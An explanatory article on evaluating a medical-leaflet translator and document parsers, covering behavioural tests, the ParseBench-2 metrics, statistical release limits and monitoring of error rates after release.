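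These results call for some caution. Doulcet and colleagues set the required drops by their own judgement and evaluated the metrics on the same kinds of test they had used to develop them, so close agreement is partly a result of the method. They have not yet tested whether the scores predict errors in the software that uses the parsed pages. Their company's parser also scored highest of all the systems tested, with 90.1 points compared with 85.7 for Claude Opus 5.5.

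The cap also applies only to the scores of individual pages. ParseBench-2 then averages those scores, which again hides severe errors. The winning parser scored 90.1 but still made 0.63 critical errors per page, or almost two for every three pages.

Mistral's parser has an optional annotation feature that raises both its overall score and its rate of critical errors. Without the feature, the parser extracts almost no data from charts, makes 2.02 critical errors per page and scores 67.8 overall. With it, the parser attempts the charts, makes 7.13 critical errors per page and scores 72.5. The feature may help people who need the chart data, but those who will use the numbers without checking them should probably leave it off.

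### Tests that change one detail at a time

Tests like the one with $4,200 are called behavioural tests because they define in advance how a program should react to a particular change. ParseBench-2 uses them on metrics. The leaflet company can use them on its detector. It can also use them on the translator, by changing the English sentence and checking whether the Spanish one changes as expected.

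Some changes to the source text should carry over exactly to the translation. If "Take 5 ml" becomes "Take 15 ml", only the number in the translation should change. Adding "not" to an instruction should reverse its meaning in the translation. Replacing one medicine's name with another's should not change the dose.

The company writes 50 sentence patterns and fills each with 40 doses and 5 frequencies, which gives 10,000 sentences. A simple program checks the numbers, units and frequencies, so people need to read only the failures. Suppose Literal fails on 60 sentences, and 55 of them contain "every other day", which it translates as "every day". The developers now know what to repair, which they could not have learned from a rate of 0.025%. The failure rate in this test does not estimate the error rate in real leaflets, where the phrase is much rarer.

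Tests of a detector or metric should also include harmless changes. A metric that deducted 15 points for any change would meet every requirement for errors in ParseBench-2, since 15 is within the range for all three levels. Doulcet and colleagues therefore give the harmless variations as much weight as all the errors together, and such a metric would score 0 out of 100 for following their policy.

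The researchers also tried a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as a judge. It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one, but when both outputs were faulty, it chose the one with the more severe error 29% of the time. A company that uses a language model to compare its translations should first test how often the model makes this mistake, because most comparisons are between two imperfect versions.

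Behavioural tests lose their value once developers train on them. A program trained on "Take 15 ml every other day" may translate that sentence correctly but fail on a similar one. The company can fill its patterns with new numbers for each test, but developers could still train on the patterns, so it keeps some secret and replaces any that it publishes. Leaflets for newly approved medicines are another good source of test sentences, since they cannot be in older training data.

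### Deciding whether to release

Before the test, the company set an upper limit of 0.1% severe errors for release. It could not require zero, because no test can show that a program never fails. A fairer standard might be the rate for professional translators, who also make severe errors. The company could measure that rate by mixing human translations into the sentences its readers check.

Literal's estimate of 0.025% is well below the limit, so it might pass with more reading. If the readers checked the other 6,000 translations in the second group and another 8,000 in the third, and found errors at the same rate as before, the upper limit would fall to about 0.09%. This would take about 580 hours. The company has to plan this second round before it sees the results of the first, because testing repeatedly until a version passes would make the limit meaningless.

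More testing would not realistically help Fluent. Its estimated rate of 0.09% is so close to the 0.1% limit that the company would need to check well over 200,000 translations to show that the true rate is below the limit. Fixing the errors would be a better use of the money.

Before printing each leaflet, the company could also have a person check the flagged sentences and any others that contain a number, a negation or a warning. In a leaflet of 100 sentences, that is about 5 flagged sentences and 20 others, which take about an hour to check. If the checkers caught every severe error in those 25 sentences, the company would only need to set a limit for the other 75. Reading 250 more of the apparently harmless translations without finding a severe error would then be enough to meet the 0.1% rule. The checkers will miss some errors, so the company should read more than that.

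Checking each translation is the better option for leaflets. The company translates a leaflet once and thousands of patients may read it, so an hour of checking adds little work per reader. A program that translates conversations in an emergency department has one reader per translation and no time for a check, so its developers would have to rely on the more expensive test.

A strict limit can also reward a program for leaving things out. Literal could avoid every wrong dose by writing "Take as your doctor has told you" wherever the English gives an amount. Doulcet and colleagues treat a missing value on a form as less serious than a wrong one because the reader can see the gap, but a patient cannot see that a warning is missing from a translated leaflet. The company therefore counts a missing or vague dose as a severe error. If the program can decline a sentence and pass it to a human translator,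 the company also reports how often the program does this.

### Counting after release

The test covered existing leaflets, but new medicines will bring new names, units and warnings. Patients who cannot read the English will report few errors, so the company has people read 2,000 random translations every month before anyone corrects them, which takes about 83 hours.

At a severe error rate of 0.025%, such a sample contains half an error on average. The company investigates when the readers find three or more, which would happen by chance in about 1.4% of months. This alarm would have an 88% chance of going off within a month if the rate rose tenfold, but only an 8% chance if the rate doubled. Monthly samples are good at detecting a sudden failure, but the company has to combine many months to notice a gradual decline.

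Automatic checks can stop some failures immediately. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a translation website that checks whether a translation is empty, cut off or still mostly in the source language. For longer texts, it also rejects a translation that has fewer than 70% of the source's paragraphs and less than 15% as many characters. This rule causes few false alarms, but it would accept a leaflet that was missing its whole section on side effects. Yu tested the checks on 14 hand-written cases and does not estimate how often they miss real failures. The leaflet company could add a stricter check that every section heading in the English has a counterpart in the Spanish.

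Each new version of the translator needs a new evaluation, even if the developers changed only its style. The company can rerun the 10,000 behavioural tests within hours, but it cannot carry over the old upper limit, because the readers did their 6,000 checks on a version that patients no longer use.
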